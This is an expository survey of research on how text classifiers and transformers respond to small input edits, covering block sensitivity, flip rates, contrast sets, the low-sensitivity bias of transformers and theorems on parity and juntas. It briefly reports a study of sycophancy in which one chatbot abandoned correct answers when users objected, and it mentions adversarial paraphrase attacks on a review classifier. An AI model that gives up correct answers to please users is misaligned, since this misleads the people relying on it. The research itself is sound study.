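In one example, the film-review sentence "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", ten words sampled to replace "funny" included "bleak" (score −1), "true" (0.5) and "honest" (+1). The ten scores have a mean of 0.21 and a mean square of 0.62, so the variance is 0.62 − 0.21², or about 0.57. Hahn and colleagues give 0.58, presumably from unrounded scores. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all ten words sampled to replace "gorgeous" were compatible with a positive label, because the neighbouring praise made negative words unlikely, and the variance was therefore zero.

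This variance is related to the flip rate but not equal to it. If the score can only be +1 or −1 and a share $q$ of the replacements gives the opposite label, the variance is $4q(1-q)$. A flip rate of 10% gives a variance of 0.36, and 50% gives 1. At 100% the variance is zero, because every replacement gives the same label.

The majority function of three inputs shows the effect of changing inputs in blocks. When all three inputs are +1, reversing one changes nothing, but replacing all three at random gives each output half the time, so the block sensitivity is 1. When the inputs are split two to one, reversing either of the two matching values changes the output, and the block sensitivity is 2. The average over the eight inputs is (2 × 1 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.75, compared with an average sensitivity of 1.5. Changing blocks can therefore reveal influence that single-token tests miss when tokens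 are redundant. In a rave review, changing any one adjective may leave the label the same, but replacing the whole phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive" can change it.

The whole text can count as one block, so a task with two equally common labels has a block sensitivity of about 1 even if the label never depends on any smaller part. Only values well above 1 are informative.

### Which tasks are sensitive

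Nobody can list every plausible replacement for a phrase and look up its correct label, so Hahn and colleagues used neural networks for both jobs. They used XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order, to generate ten replacements for each block, and RoBERTa, which they had trained on each task, to label the results. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible blocks, and they tried at most $8n + 256$ of them, mainly runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens, so their estimates tend to be too low. When they tried every block on 20 film-review sentences short enough to allow it, the average estimate rose from 1.35 to 1.59, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95. Estimates from single-word blocks alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the full measure, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who can only run single-word tests.

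They estimated the sensitivity of 15 tasks this way. Sentiment, subjectivity and opinion classification had low sensitivity, with most texts below 3. Detecting duplicate questions on Quora was also low. The highest averages were for three tasks that require some reasoning: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and WSC (what a pronoun refers to).

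The "gorgeous" sentence has one sensitive block and a score of 0.93, while the "painfully funny" sentence has three and a score of 1.88. In an RTE example, the first sentence reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the second that he worked there. The models found five sensitive blocks, and changing "Apple" to "Google" in the second sentence or the man's name in the first is enough to flip the answer.

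In film reviews, sensitivity was higher when a sentence mixed favourable and unfavourable phrases. Sentence length made no difference once the regression controlled for that mixture. A test set of mixed reviews should therefore produce more flips than one of wholly positive or wholly negative reviews, even with a perfect classifier.

Simpler models also tended to do worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues measured how far each model cut the errors of a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Across tasks, the correlation between this reduction and sensitivity was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for a BiLSTM, an older recurrent network that reads text in both directions. For RoBERTa, it was −0.05.

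There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble for the averaging model. Suppose a classifier averages features of $k$ neighbouring words and passes the average to a final function. If $C$ is the largest length of a feature vector and $L$ the steepest slope of the final function, then

$$bs(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2k^2.$$

The limit does not depend on the length of the text. Rewriting $m$ of $n$ words shifts the average by at most a constant times $m/n$. The variance grows with the square of $m/n$, and these squares sum to at most 1 over all the blocks. With $L = C = k = 1$, the limit is 2. Trained models can have larger constants, so the limit may be loose in practice.

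Some of the correlation across tasks could arise because RTE and MRPC require comparing two sentences, and the averaging model merged both into one average, which would hurt its accuracy whatever the sensitivity. But in film reviews, where each input is a single sentence, the averaging model and the BiLSTM were also less accurate on more sensitive sentences. RoBERTa was more accurate than either on these sentences, but its errors were concentrated there too. This concentration may be partly circular, because a sentence near RoBERTa's own decision boundary is both easy to flip and easy to misclassify.

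### Checking the estimates against people

If RoBERTa is brittle, its flips will make a task look more sensitive than it is. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the rewritten versions of 60 film-review sentences and 30 RTE items. RoBERTa matched the most common human answer 85% of the time on film reviews and 72% on RTE, while individual annotators matched it 92% and 79% of the time. Block sensitivities computed from human labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 on film reviews and 0.91 on RTE. The human labels gave lower values on RTE, so RoBERTa probably flipped too often there. RTE was still more sensitive than film reviews, by about 1.3 in a regression on the human-labelled values.

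A second experiment used thirty people instead of models. They rewrote sentences to reverse the label and earned a bonus for each additional separate part they could change to do so. They found more such parts in RTE items, although they could edit only one of the two sentences. For individual texts, the number of edits rose by about 6% per unit of estimated sensitivity, a small but statistically significant effect.

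A weak model causes the opposite problem. The BiLSTM does no better than chance on RTE, and its sensitivity there was about 0.5 for every item. On film reviews, its estimates correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.36 for the sentences it classified correctly, but there was no significant correlation for the rest. A low flip rate from a poor classifier is therefore no evidence that the task is insensitive. If people can reverse the label in many places but the classifier's label rarely changes, the classifier has not learned the task.

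### Finding sensitive words with a bandit

Block sensitivity takes too many runs to compute for every text in a large dataset. Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, went back to single words and used a multi-armed bandit to decide which ones to test. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and has to learn which pay out without wasting too many coins on the others. Here each word in the dataset is a machine and a flip is a payout. Each of 200,000 rounds works as follows:

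1. For each word, the algorithm draws a random number from a distribution that represents the current guess about its sensitivity, then picks the word with the highest number. Words that seem sensitive come up often, but others still get a turn.
2. It masks the chosen word in every sentence that contains it, and a language model suggests ten replacements for each. It discards any that restore the original word.
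3. The classifier labels the new sentences. Each sentence earns a reward that grows with the number of flips.
4. The algorithm combines the reward $r_1$ of a random sentence with the highest reward $r_2$ into $L = 0.9\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2$. If $L$ is above zero, it becomes 1.
5. The word's "global sensitivity" $G$ changes to $(N G + L)/(N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of times the word has come up.

Global sensitivity describes the word that the algorithm removes, while κ describes the word that an experimenter inserts. Because of the rounding in step 4, a word gets the same score whether replacing it causes a flip in one sentence or in all of them, which favours common words. Suppose each replacement has an independent 1% chance of causing a flip. A word in 5 sentences gets 50 replacements and a 39% chance of scoring 1, while a word in 50 sentences gets 500 replacements and a 99% chance. $G$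 is therefore a poor estimate of how often replacing a word changes the label, though it may still be useful for finding words whose replacement can change the label in at least one sentence.

Pandey and colleagues tested it on about 34,000 airline tweets from CheckList, a toolkit that builds test sentences from templates. Some templates swap a name or place, which should not affect sentiment, while others add a phrase such as "You are exceptional", which should. The estimates were mostly as expected: 0.04 for "Newark", 0.09 for "Jeremy", 0.62 for "exceptional" and 0.76 for "creepy". Of 104 words with estimates above 0.9, 83 could flip at least one sentence in a test sample, although this is a weak test because a single flip was enough. With a different standard rule for picking words, every word's estimate was either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

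They then asked whether sensitivity could be used in place of accuracy when the data has no labels. They sorted the words of each language into ten bins by global sensitivity and compared the resulting distribution with the one for English, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. Languages whose distributions differed more from the English one tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.75 for hate-speech detection in eight languages and −0.91 for inference in five.

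These figures are very uncertain because they cover so few languages. The usual 95% intervals run from about −0.10 to −0.95 for hate speech and from −0.14 to −0.99 for inference. The hate-speech datasets also come from different sources in different languages, which could affect both the words and the accuracy. Another problem is that one measure of sensitivity cannot replace another. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and compared two ways of prompting a Llama model. The flip rates were similar, at 54.7% and 53.3%, but a measure of how unevenly the model treated the answer positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

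In one CheckList result, a random Twitter username had a sensitivity of 0.93, higher than "creepy". Unlike "creepy", a username should not affect sentiment. The bandit receives only the classifier's labels, so its results don't distinguish mistakes from correct responses.

### Correct and incorrect flips

To interpret a flip rate, one has to separate the edits that changed the correct label from those that did not. For a task with two labels and a classifier that was right about the original text, there are four outcomes:

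| | Prediction flips | Prediction stays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label changes | Correct flip | Missed flip |
| Correct label stays | Incorrect flip | Correctly stable |

The flip rate should be 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. An overall flip rate mixes the two, so it needs to be compared with the share of pairs whose correct answer changes. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) provides an example of this baseline. It changed one condition in the description of a task, without regard to the outcome, and asked whether a software tool still suited the task. The correct answer changed in 62 of 408 usable pairs, or 15.2%, so a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 15.2%. A classifier that was right about every original but flipped only on 62 pairs whose correct answer had not changed would have the same flip rate, yet it would get 124 of the edited versions wrong.

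The table leaves out flips that correct an error, which *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) calls helpful. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that when users objected to a chatbot's answer, the change sometimes corrected an error and sometimes introduced one. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working.

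The most direct way to sort flips is to have people label both versions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical triage in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description, and three physicians judged each version, with none seeing two versions of the same case. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, the accuracy of five language models fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the cases were selected for a stable physician majority. The main finding is the models' losses, which are net figures, so the number of flips could be much larger.

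An attack can look much less successful once people label its outputs. Pandey and colleagues trained a paraphrasing program to flip a film-review classifier's predictions, and their most successful version flipped the prediction for 93% of reviews. When two of the team read 100 of its paraphrases, they accepted only 26% as genuine adversarial examples.

Contrast sets test the first row of the table. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, without using a model to choose them. These edits usually change the correct label, whereas an adversarial attack must leave it unchanged. Sometimes changing one word is enough. In one example, a colonel's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.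 Most examples took between one and three minutes to edit.

BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set of film reviews but 84.2% on edited versions of 488 reviews, while people scored about 94% on both. BERT got both the original and the edited version right in 77.8% of cases, which Gardner and colleagues call its contrast consistency. If its accuracy on these 488 originals was also 93.8%, it got the original right and the edited version wrong in 16.0% of cases, so its label failed to flip for about 17% of the reviews it had first got right. This is not a single-token rate, because many of the edits change several phrases. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can show that a classifier is faulty but not that it is good, because experts cover only a few of the possible edits.

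Missed flips can be common even for a one-word change. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped pivotal words in programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and ran the resulting code on the tests for the original problem. A program that solves the new problem should fail those tests, but only 54% of the programs from six 2025 language models did. That figure overstates how often the models responded to the change, since they also failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems.

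An edit meant to change a text's label may not change it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), two crowd workers separately rewrote each film review to reverse its label, and the researchers rejected both versions for 60 reviews. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether language models could catch such failures in edited restaurant reviews. Two models rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the label as intended, but they also rejected half of those that people considered correct.

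Discarding good edits matters if they are also the hard ones. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be more acceptable than the other. When three language models chose the better sentence in English pairs, they agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended label lacked majority support. A single person caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so these percentages are rough, and the gap was smaller in Quebec French. The effect on scores is clearer. Across both languages, removing the pairs that one language model had flagged raised the accuracy of ten other models by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random did. A researcher who lets a language model decide which edits preserve the label could likewise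 lose the edits on which classifiers err most, and report too few incorrect flips.

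## Transformers compared with other networks

Two networks can learn the same task equally well and still respond differently when one token changes. Most studies compare transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a running memory. On strings of bits, transformers usually learn functions with lower flip rates than LSTMs do, which researchers call a low-sensitivity bias. There is less evidence on real text, and the results of the two main studies conflict.

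### Experiments on bit strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues first tested untrained transformers and LSTMs with random weights, measuring how often reversing one random bit of a 20-bit input changed the output (the flip rate). A function picked at random from all functions of 20 bits has a flip rate close to 50%. With weights drawn from a wide range (−10 to 10), the transformers' flip rates clustered near zero, while the LSTMs' were typically much higher, though still below 50%. With the smaller weights normally used to start training, both had low flip rates, and the transformers' were again lower.

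Parity is the extreme case of sensitivity, since changing any one input bit flips the output. Among 10 million small random LSTMs with 5-bit inputs, about one in 30,000 computed parity, while none of 10 million transformers did. By the 3/n rule for zero counts, the true share among such transformers is below about one in 3.3 million, so parity is at least a hundred times rarer among them than among the LSTMs.

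The next experiment trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. The labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. Two random 40-bit strings differ in about 20 places, so the training set almost never contains two that differ in a single bit. The labels therefore hardly constrain the flip rate, and any difference must come from the networks and how they train. Flip rates rose during training for both, but once the networks had memorised every label, the transformers consistently had lower rates than the LSTMs.

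Bhattamishra and colleagues next tested the networks on sparse functions, where the label depends on only a few positions. In one test, the label followed a random rule on 5 of 50 bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers learned the rule perfectly on all ten datasets. The LSTMs reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, but scored below 75% on new strings. On sparse functions like these, the transformers' flip rates matched the true rule's, while LSTMs that memorised the training data had much higher flip rates.

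The contrast is clearest on a mixed dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits, where the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of just four. LSTMs were almost always right on new strings of the all-bits type and at chance on the four-bit type, while transformers showed the reverse.

Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that the low-sensitivity bias explains the transformers' success on sparse functions. The transformers also had no clear advantage in two settings. Both kinds of network failed when the label was the parity of 5 bits out of 100, and they did about equally well when filler symbols between the bits made the input length vary. Real text is closer to the second setting, since the decisive word of a review can appear anywhere.

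### Extending the measure to words and images

For inputs other than bits, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, add random noise to one token's vector and count how often the label changes. If $e_\tau$ is the vector at position $\tau$, they replace it with

$$\tilde{e}_\tau = e_\tau + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

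and average the flips over all positions and inputs. The result is a flip rate with noise as the alteration rule. It works for images as well, because a vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token.

They used noise because they could control its size, whereas a random replacement word may be far from the original. In the text experiments, however, the noise was large. They rescaled each word's vector so that its entries had a variance of about 1, then added noise with a variance of 15. The noise was nearly four times as large as a typical entry, so it came closer to erasing the word than to altering it slightly.

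The table gives the flip rates after training. RoBERTa here has the standard architecture but was trained without the usual pre-training on large amounts of text, while the ImageNet networks were pre-trained.

| Task | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5% (ViT-small) | 8.3% (ResNet-18) |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1.9% (ViT/L-16) | 3.4% (ConvNext) |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.2% (RoBERTa) | 15% (LSTM) |
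| Are two Quora questions duplicates? (QQP) | 3% (RoBERTa) | 9% (LSTM) |

Splitting images into patches does not explain the gap. ConvMixer, a network that also uses patches but has no attention, had a flip rate of 8.3% on CIFAR-10, the same as ResNet-18.

The gap depends on the alteration rule. ResNet-18's predictions flipped 17 times as often as ViT-small's when Vasudeva and colleagues concentrated the noise on one patch, but only about twice as often when they spread weaker noise over the whole picture. This suggests that transformers are especially stable when all of the change falls on one token. The researchers prefer single-token noise because it separates the architectures better, but that reasoning is circular if the question is whether the architectures differ.

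The transformer's flips were also spread more evenly across positions in the text. The LSTM's flip rate rose towards the end of the text, which it had processed most recently, while RoBERTa's was roughly level apart from bumps at the special token it uses to compute its prediction.

A flat profile does not rule out imbalance within individual texts. Suppose every text has 20 tokens and exactly one of them, at a random position, decides the label. Each position then has a flip rate of 5%, so the profile is flat even though a single token accounts for all the flips in each text.

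A low flip rate also does not show how many tokens a transformer uses. Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial texts in which either of two cues was enough to classify every text correctly. One cue was a special token that always matched the label, and the other was a majority vote among common tokens. A small attention model relied on the special token when it appeared three times and the vote was split 3 to 2, but relied on the vote when the special token appeared once and the vote was split 12 to 5.

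In both cases the model learned to use the evidence that a single change was less likely to overturn. Relying on the special token would give a flip rate of 0% in the first case and 3.4% in the second, while relying on the vote would give 29% and 0%. The researchers tested this by replacing all copies of the special token with the one for the opposite label. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and stayed high in the second. Changing one token at a time could not have shown which evidence the model used, because the flip rate was low in both cases.

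### Training that penalises sensitivity

Networks can be trained directly for low sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two methods on a vision transformer, and both lowered its flip rate. The first added noisy copies of the training images, with their original labels, to the training data. The second added a loss term that penalized the squared difference between the network's outputs for an image and for the same image with noise in one random patch.

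The tests used CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs damaged by blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortion. Vision transformers already did better than convolutional networks on almost all of these corruptions. Both methods improved the transformers further, particularly on noise and blur, which are the corruptions most like the noise in training.

CIFAR-10-C consists of images corrupted by fixed procedures, not by a search for corruptions that fool a particular classifier. The experiment therefore shows that training for low sensitivity can help against accidental damage to images, but it gives no direct evidence about adversarial attacks on text, where an attacker can choose the worst word for each sentence.

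### The disagreement on text

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on film reviews, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. They report this as a negative result for their hypothesis. Vasudeva and colleagues found lower sensitivity in transformers on both of their text datasets, but neither dataset was about sentiment.

| | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Vasudeva and colleagues |
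|---|---|---|
| Task | Sentiment of film reviews (SST, IMDB) | Comparing two sentences or questions (MRPC, QQP) |
| Alteration | Random words; noise of variance 15 | Noise of variance 15 |
| Word vectors before noise | As learned | Rescaled to a common size |
| Texts for the measurement | Held out from training | Training texts, with similar results on held-out texts |
| Pre-training | None | None |
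| Transformers less sensitive at the end? | No | Yes |

Pre-training cannot explain the difference, because neither comparison used it. Nor can the choice between training texts and new texts, which had little effect on the second study's results. The use of noise instead of replacement words is not enough to explain it either, because the first study tried noise of the same variance.

The rescaling might matter because if one network learns larger word vectors than the other, the same noise disturbs it less, and a comparison without rescaling would be misleading. But a difference in vector size cannot explain the first study's results with random replacement words, which involved no noise.

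The task is a more likely explanation. An LSTM that compares two sentences has to keep the first in memory while it reads the second, and changes near the end could easily change the result. A sentiment classifier can often rely on a few strong words, which both kinds of network do well.

The gap on MRPC is also somewhat suspect. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell found MRPC to be among the most sensitive of their 15 tasks, so a flip rate of 0.2% is surprisingly low for a network that has learned it. A network that had mostly memorised its training pairs, or that gave nearly every pair the same label, could have the same flip rate. The threefold gap on QQP is more convincing because QQP requires few flips. Running both measures on all four datasets would show whether the task is the cause.

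Pre-training may matter more in practice than the choice between these architectures. On SST, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that a pre-trained RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate on new sentences than the transformers and LSTMs they had trained from scratch. Among the networks they trained, those more sensitive to random word changes tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

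### Why one token's effect shrinks with length

There is a mathematical reason to expect low sensitivity from transformers, at least on long inputs. Attention first gives each token $j$ a score $a_j$, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{a_k}}.$$

Researchers call this soft attention because every token gets some weight. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight a token can have is $e^2/(e^2 + n - 1)$, which is 45% in a text of 10 tokens, 7% in one of 100 and 0.7% in one of 1,000. Changing a token can shift the weighted average only roughly in proportion to the token's weight, so the effect shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

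Adding layers makes the constant larger, but the total effect still falls as $1/n$. In the second layer, the change reaches the answer by two routes. One is directly from the altered token, which has a weight of about $1/n$. The other is through the remaining tokens. Each of these now carries a change of about $1/n$ and has a weight of about $1/n$, and there are about $n$ of them, so together they contribute about another $1/n$.

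Transformers easily learn to output the first bit of a long string, although this argument, taken alone, implies that they should struggle to do so. One way to avoid the limit is for attention scores to grow with the length of the text. If one token has a score of $2\ln n$ and the others have zero, its weight is 99% at $n = 100$ and closer to 1 on longer texts. This works for functions that depend on a few positions, but not for parity, because parity depends on every token and the weights must add up to 1.

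Layer normalisation is the other way to get around the limit on a single token's influence. It rescales each vector by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is tiny, so the division magnifies small differences between vectors. For example, a difference of 0.01 between the vectors for two inputs becomes a difference of 1 if both have a standard deviation of 0.01. With enough magnification, a transformer can compute parity, and Chiang and Cholak built one by hand that does so. Training rarely finds such a solution except on short inputs.

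### Why parity is hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin explain this failure in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* with two theorems. Let $as_n(f)$ be the average sensitivity of the function $f$ on inputs of $n$ bits. Let $B(x)$ be the total magnification by layer normalisation on input $x$, $H$ the number of attention heads (parallel attention computations) per layer, and $C$ a constant that grows with the size of the network's weights. Their first result is

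$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[B(x)^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

A sensitive function therefore requires large weights, strong magnification or both. For parity, the average sensitivity is $n$, and the first term on the right is about 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000. The requirement keeps growing with input length. The average sensitivity of majority grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so majority does not impose this growing requirement.

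The second theorem concerns what happens if someone slightly changes the network's weights. Suppose the network outputs exactly +1 or −1, and let $L$ be the average squared change in its output after a tiny random change to the weights. For a wide network and long enough inputs, $L$ is at least about

$$\frac{as_n(f)}{n},$$

however tiny the change to the weights. This quantity is the flip rate at a random position. A high flip rate on long inputs thus forces the network to be fragile in its weights.

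For parity the bound is 1. Replacing every correct answer with 0, which carries no information about the label, would give the same average squared change. The proof relies on the magnification that parity needs, which occurs only when the entries of a vector are almost exactly equal. A random change to the weights nearly always destroys this near-equality, which removes most of the magnification and therefore the sensitivity.

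Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to find a solution that fails as soon as the weights are slightly off. Even if a network learns parity on short inputs, tiny errors in its weights ruin the result on longer ones. In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that this fragility rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for the function that returns the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In networks learning parity on 25 bits, fragility jumped when the loss dropped to zero.

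The problem disappears when a transformer outputs intermediate results. If it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With these intermediate outputs, the fragility stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

The theorems cover encoders such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, but not language models that read only from left to right. They describe the solutions available to training, not how training proceeds. They predict difficulty only when the flip rate stays high as inputs grow longer, which it does not in a sentiment task where a few words matter.

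### Strings that no single change can flip

An average can hide a lot of variation between inputs, so Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how many strings have each level of sensitivity. They proved that a transformer with random weights, on all sufficiently long inputs, almost surely has some strings whose label no single change can flip. For a network with $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ entries, the number of such strings of length $N$ is at least

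$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}.$$

Parity has no strings whose output stays the same under every single-bit change. Neither does the function that returns the first bit, since changing that bit always flips the output. The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of only 1, so the earlier theorems did not rule it out. The new result shows that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute either function once inputs are long enough. The result does not rule out majority, because most of its inputs have too large a majority for one bit to change the output.

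The guarantee may apply only to very long strings. With BERT's 12 layers and 768 entries per vector, the exponent is about 27. Below roughly 200 bits, $N^{27}$ is larger than the total number of strings, so the guarantee cannot apply. In practice, all the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained on the first-bit function learned it perfectly at length 100.

The theorem's guarantee covers only about $10^{81}$ of the roughly $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so it is compatible with almost any flip rate on a random test set. In experiments, the effect was much stronger than the theorem requires. The vast majority of 100-bit strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it in random transformers.

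These results depend on layer normalisation being able to magnify without limit. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues show that if such a transformer must keep a fixed distance from the decision threshold, it gives all inputs of the same length the same label once they are long enough. But with a common constant of 0.00001 and 12 layers, the limit is about $10^{30}$, so this may happen only on inputs far longer than any text.

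### When low sensitivity leads to the wrong function

A preference for low sensitivity helps when the true rule has low sensitivity, but it can mislead when a simpler rule fits the data just as well. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on strings in which noise had reversed some of the bits, but kept the labels of the original strings. They then tested the networks on clean strings.

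Transformers did well on parity and on majority with an odd number of votes, where the rule that is best on clean strings is also best on noisy ones. On sparse majority functions with modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers typically failed to learn the true rule, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. They did worse when the best rule for noisy data was much less sensitive than the true one.

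For example, one test function gives the label 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 20%. If a noisy string has two ones among those bits, the probability that the original had three or four is 51.8%, so the best guess is 1, even though a clean string with two ones has the label 0. The best rule for noisy data is therefore to predict 1 for two, three or four ones.

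| Rule for label 1 | Correct on noisy strings | Correct on clean strings | Flip rate over the eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four ones (true) | 62.0% | 100% | 44% |
| Two, three or four ones | 62.4% | 89.1% | 33% |

The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. On clean strings, that rule's prediction fails to flip when the number of ones rises from two to three, and flips incorrectly when the number rises from one to two. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising their training data.

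Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded high sensitivity, the opposite of the penalty Vasudeva's team used on images. Transformers trained this way learned the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The method usually failed on another function for which the wrong rule was much more accurate on noisy data.

The low-sensitivity bias is probably not the only cause of the failure. The wrong rule is 0.4 points more accurate on noisy strings, so with unlimited data even a network with no bias would eventually learn it. The noise was also heavy. At noise rates below about 10%, the true rule was usually the most accurate on noisy data too, so occasional typos in otherwise clean text would be much less likely to cause this failure.

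## Language models in which a few tokens decide the output

Transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity, but the average does not show how the flips are distributed among the tokens. Suppose two classifiers read five-token texts. The five positions have influences of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 in the first classifier, and 0.10 each in the second. Both classifiers have an average sensitivity of 0.5, so a change at a random position flips 10% of predictions. However, the first position accounts for 60% of the flips in the first classifier and only 20% in the second.

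### Ranked influence and top-k shares

A ranked influence curve shows this difference. To draw one, sort the influences from largest to smallest and plot their running total as a share of the sum. The uneven classifier's curve rises through 60%, 80%, 90% and 96% to 100%, while the even one's is a straight line. The height of the curve at $k$ is the top-$k$ share, the fraction of all flips that come from the $k$ most influential positions:

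$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{Inf}_{(j)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Inf}_{(j)}},$$

where $\mathrm{Inf}_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest influence. The share is only informative alongside the average sensitivity. If the average sensitivity is 0.001, one position may account for every flip and still almost never flip anything.

Researchers also calculate top-$k$ shares for vocabulary entries by adding up the flips from every place where a word or symbol occurs. These shares depend on how often each entry occurs. If a 200-token program contains 30 line breaks and every position has the same influence, line breaks account for 15% of the flips.

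### Functions that depend on a few inputs

A $k$-junta is a function that depends on at most $k$ of its inputs. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each $\pm 1$, then sign(3a+b+c) is a 1-junta, because only $a$ affects the output. A real classifier rarely ignores a token completely, so it is more useful to ask whether some $k$-junta gives nearly the same outputs.

If the inputs are independent random bits, the ranked influences give a lower bound on how often a function of only the top $k$ inputs can agree with the original. Let $r$ be the sum of the influences outside the top $k$. Replacing those less influential inputs, one at a time, with fresh random bits changes the output with probability at most $r/2$, because each replacement changes the bit only half the time. Some fixed setting of those inputs must preserve the output at least as often as random settings do on average, so some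 function of the top $k$ inputs alone agrees with the original on at least a fraction $1 - r/2$ of all input strings. For example, if the average sensitivity is 0.5 and ten positions have 90% of the influence, $r$ is 0.05 and the agreement is at least 97.5%.

Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) requires only the average sensitivity. If a function's average sensitivity is low, the function agrees on almost all inputs with one that depends on a limited number of input positions, and that number does not grow with the length of the input. If $I$ is the average sensitivity and $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which the two functions may disagree, the limit is $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$, where $O$ stands for an unspecified constant factor.

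The proof in O'Donnell gives an explicit limit of $(I^3/\varepsilon^2) \cdot 9^{I/\varepsilon}$ inputs. With an average sensitivity $I$ of 1 and a disagreement $\varepsilon$ of 10%, the limit is about 350 billion inputs, so it places no restriction on a text of 256 tokens.

A better proof could lower the constants but not remove the exponential growth. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) illustrates this with the tribes function, which divides its inputs into groups and is true if every input in at least one group is true. With 16 groups of four (64 inputs), the average sensitivity is 3.0. With 64 groups of six (384 inputs), it is only 4.4, even though all the inputs are equally influential. A function can therefore have low average sensitivity and still depend on hundreds of inputs.

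The theorem also assumes that each bit is equally likely to take either value, whereas most words are absent from most texts. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) gives a counterexample for unequal odds, equivalent to a filter that flags a text if it contains any of 100 rare words. If each word has a 1% chance of appearing and the alteration redraws a word's presence at those odds, the influences add up to only 0.73, but no function of a handful of the words closely approximates the filter.

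### Influence in GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how influence was distributed over 256-token inputs to GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. They did not count flips. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to each token's input vector and averaged its absolute size over many inputs, a measure called geometric influence:

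$$I^{\mathcal{G}}[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,|\partial_i f|.$$

Squared influences can be misleading when the output is a number instead of a label, which is a reason to use absolute influences. *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013) describes a function that adds up $n$ inputs of +1 or −1, divides by $\sqrt{n}$ and cuts off the result at −1 and +1. Its squared influences total at most 1 for any $n$, yet no function of half the inputs approximates it well. With 256 inputs, its absolute influences total about 11, which correctly indicates that it depends on many inputs. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) proves a version of Friedgut's theorem for absolute influences.

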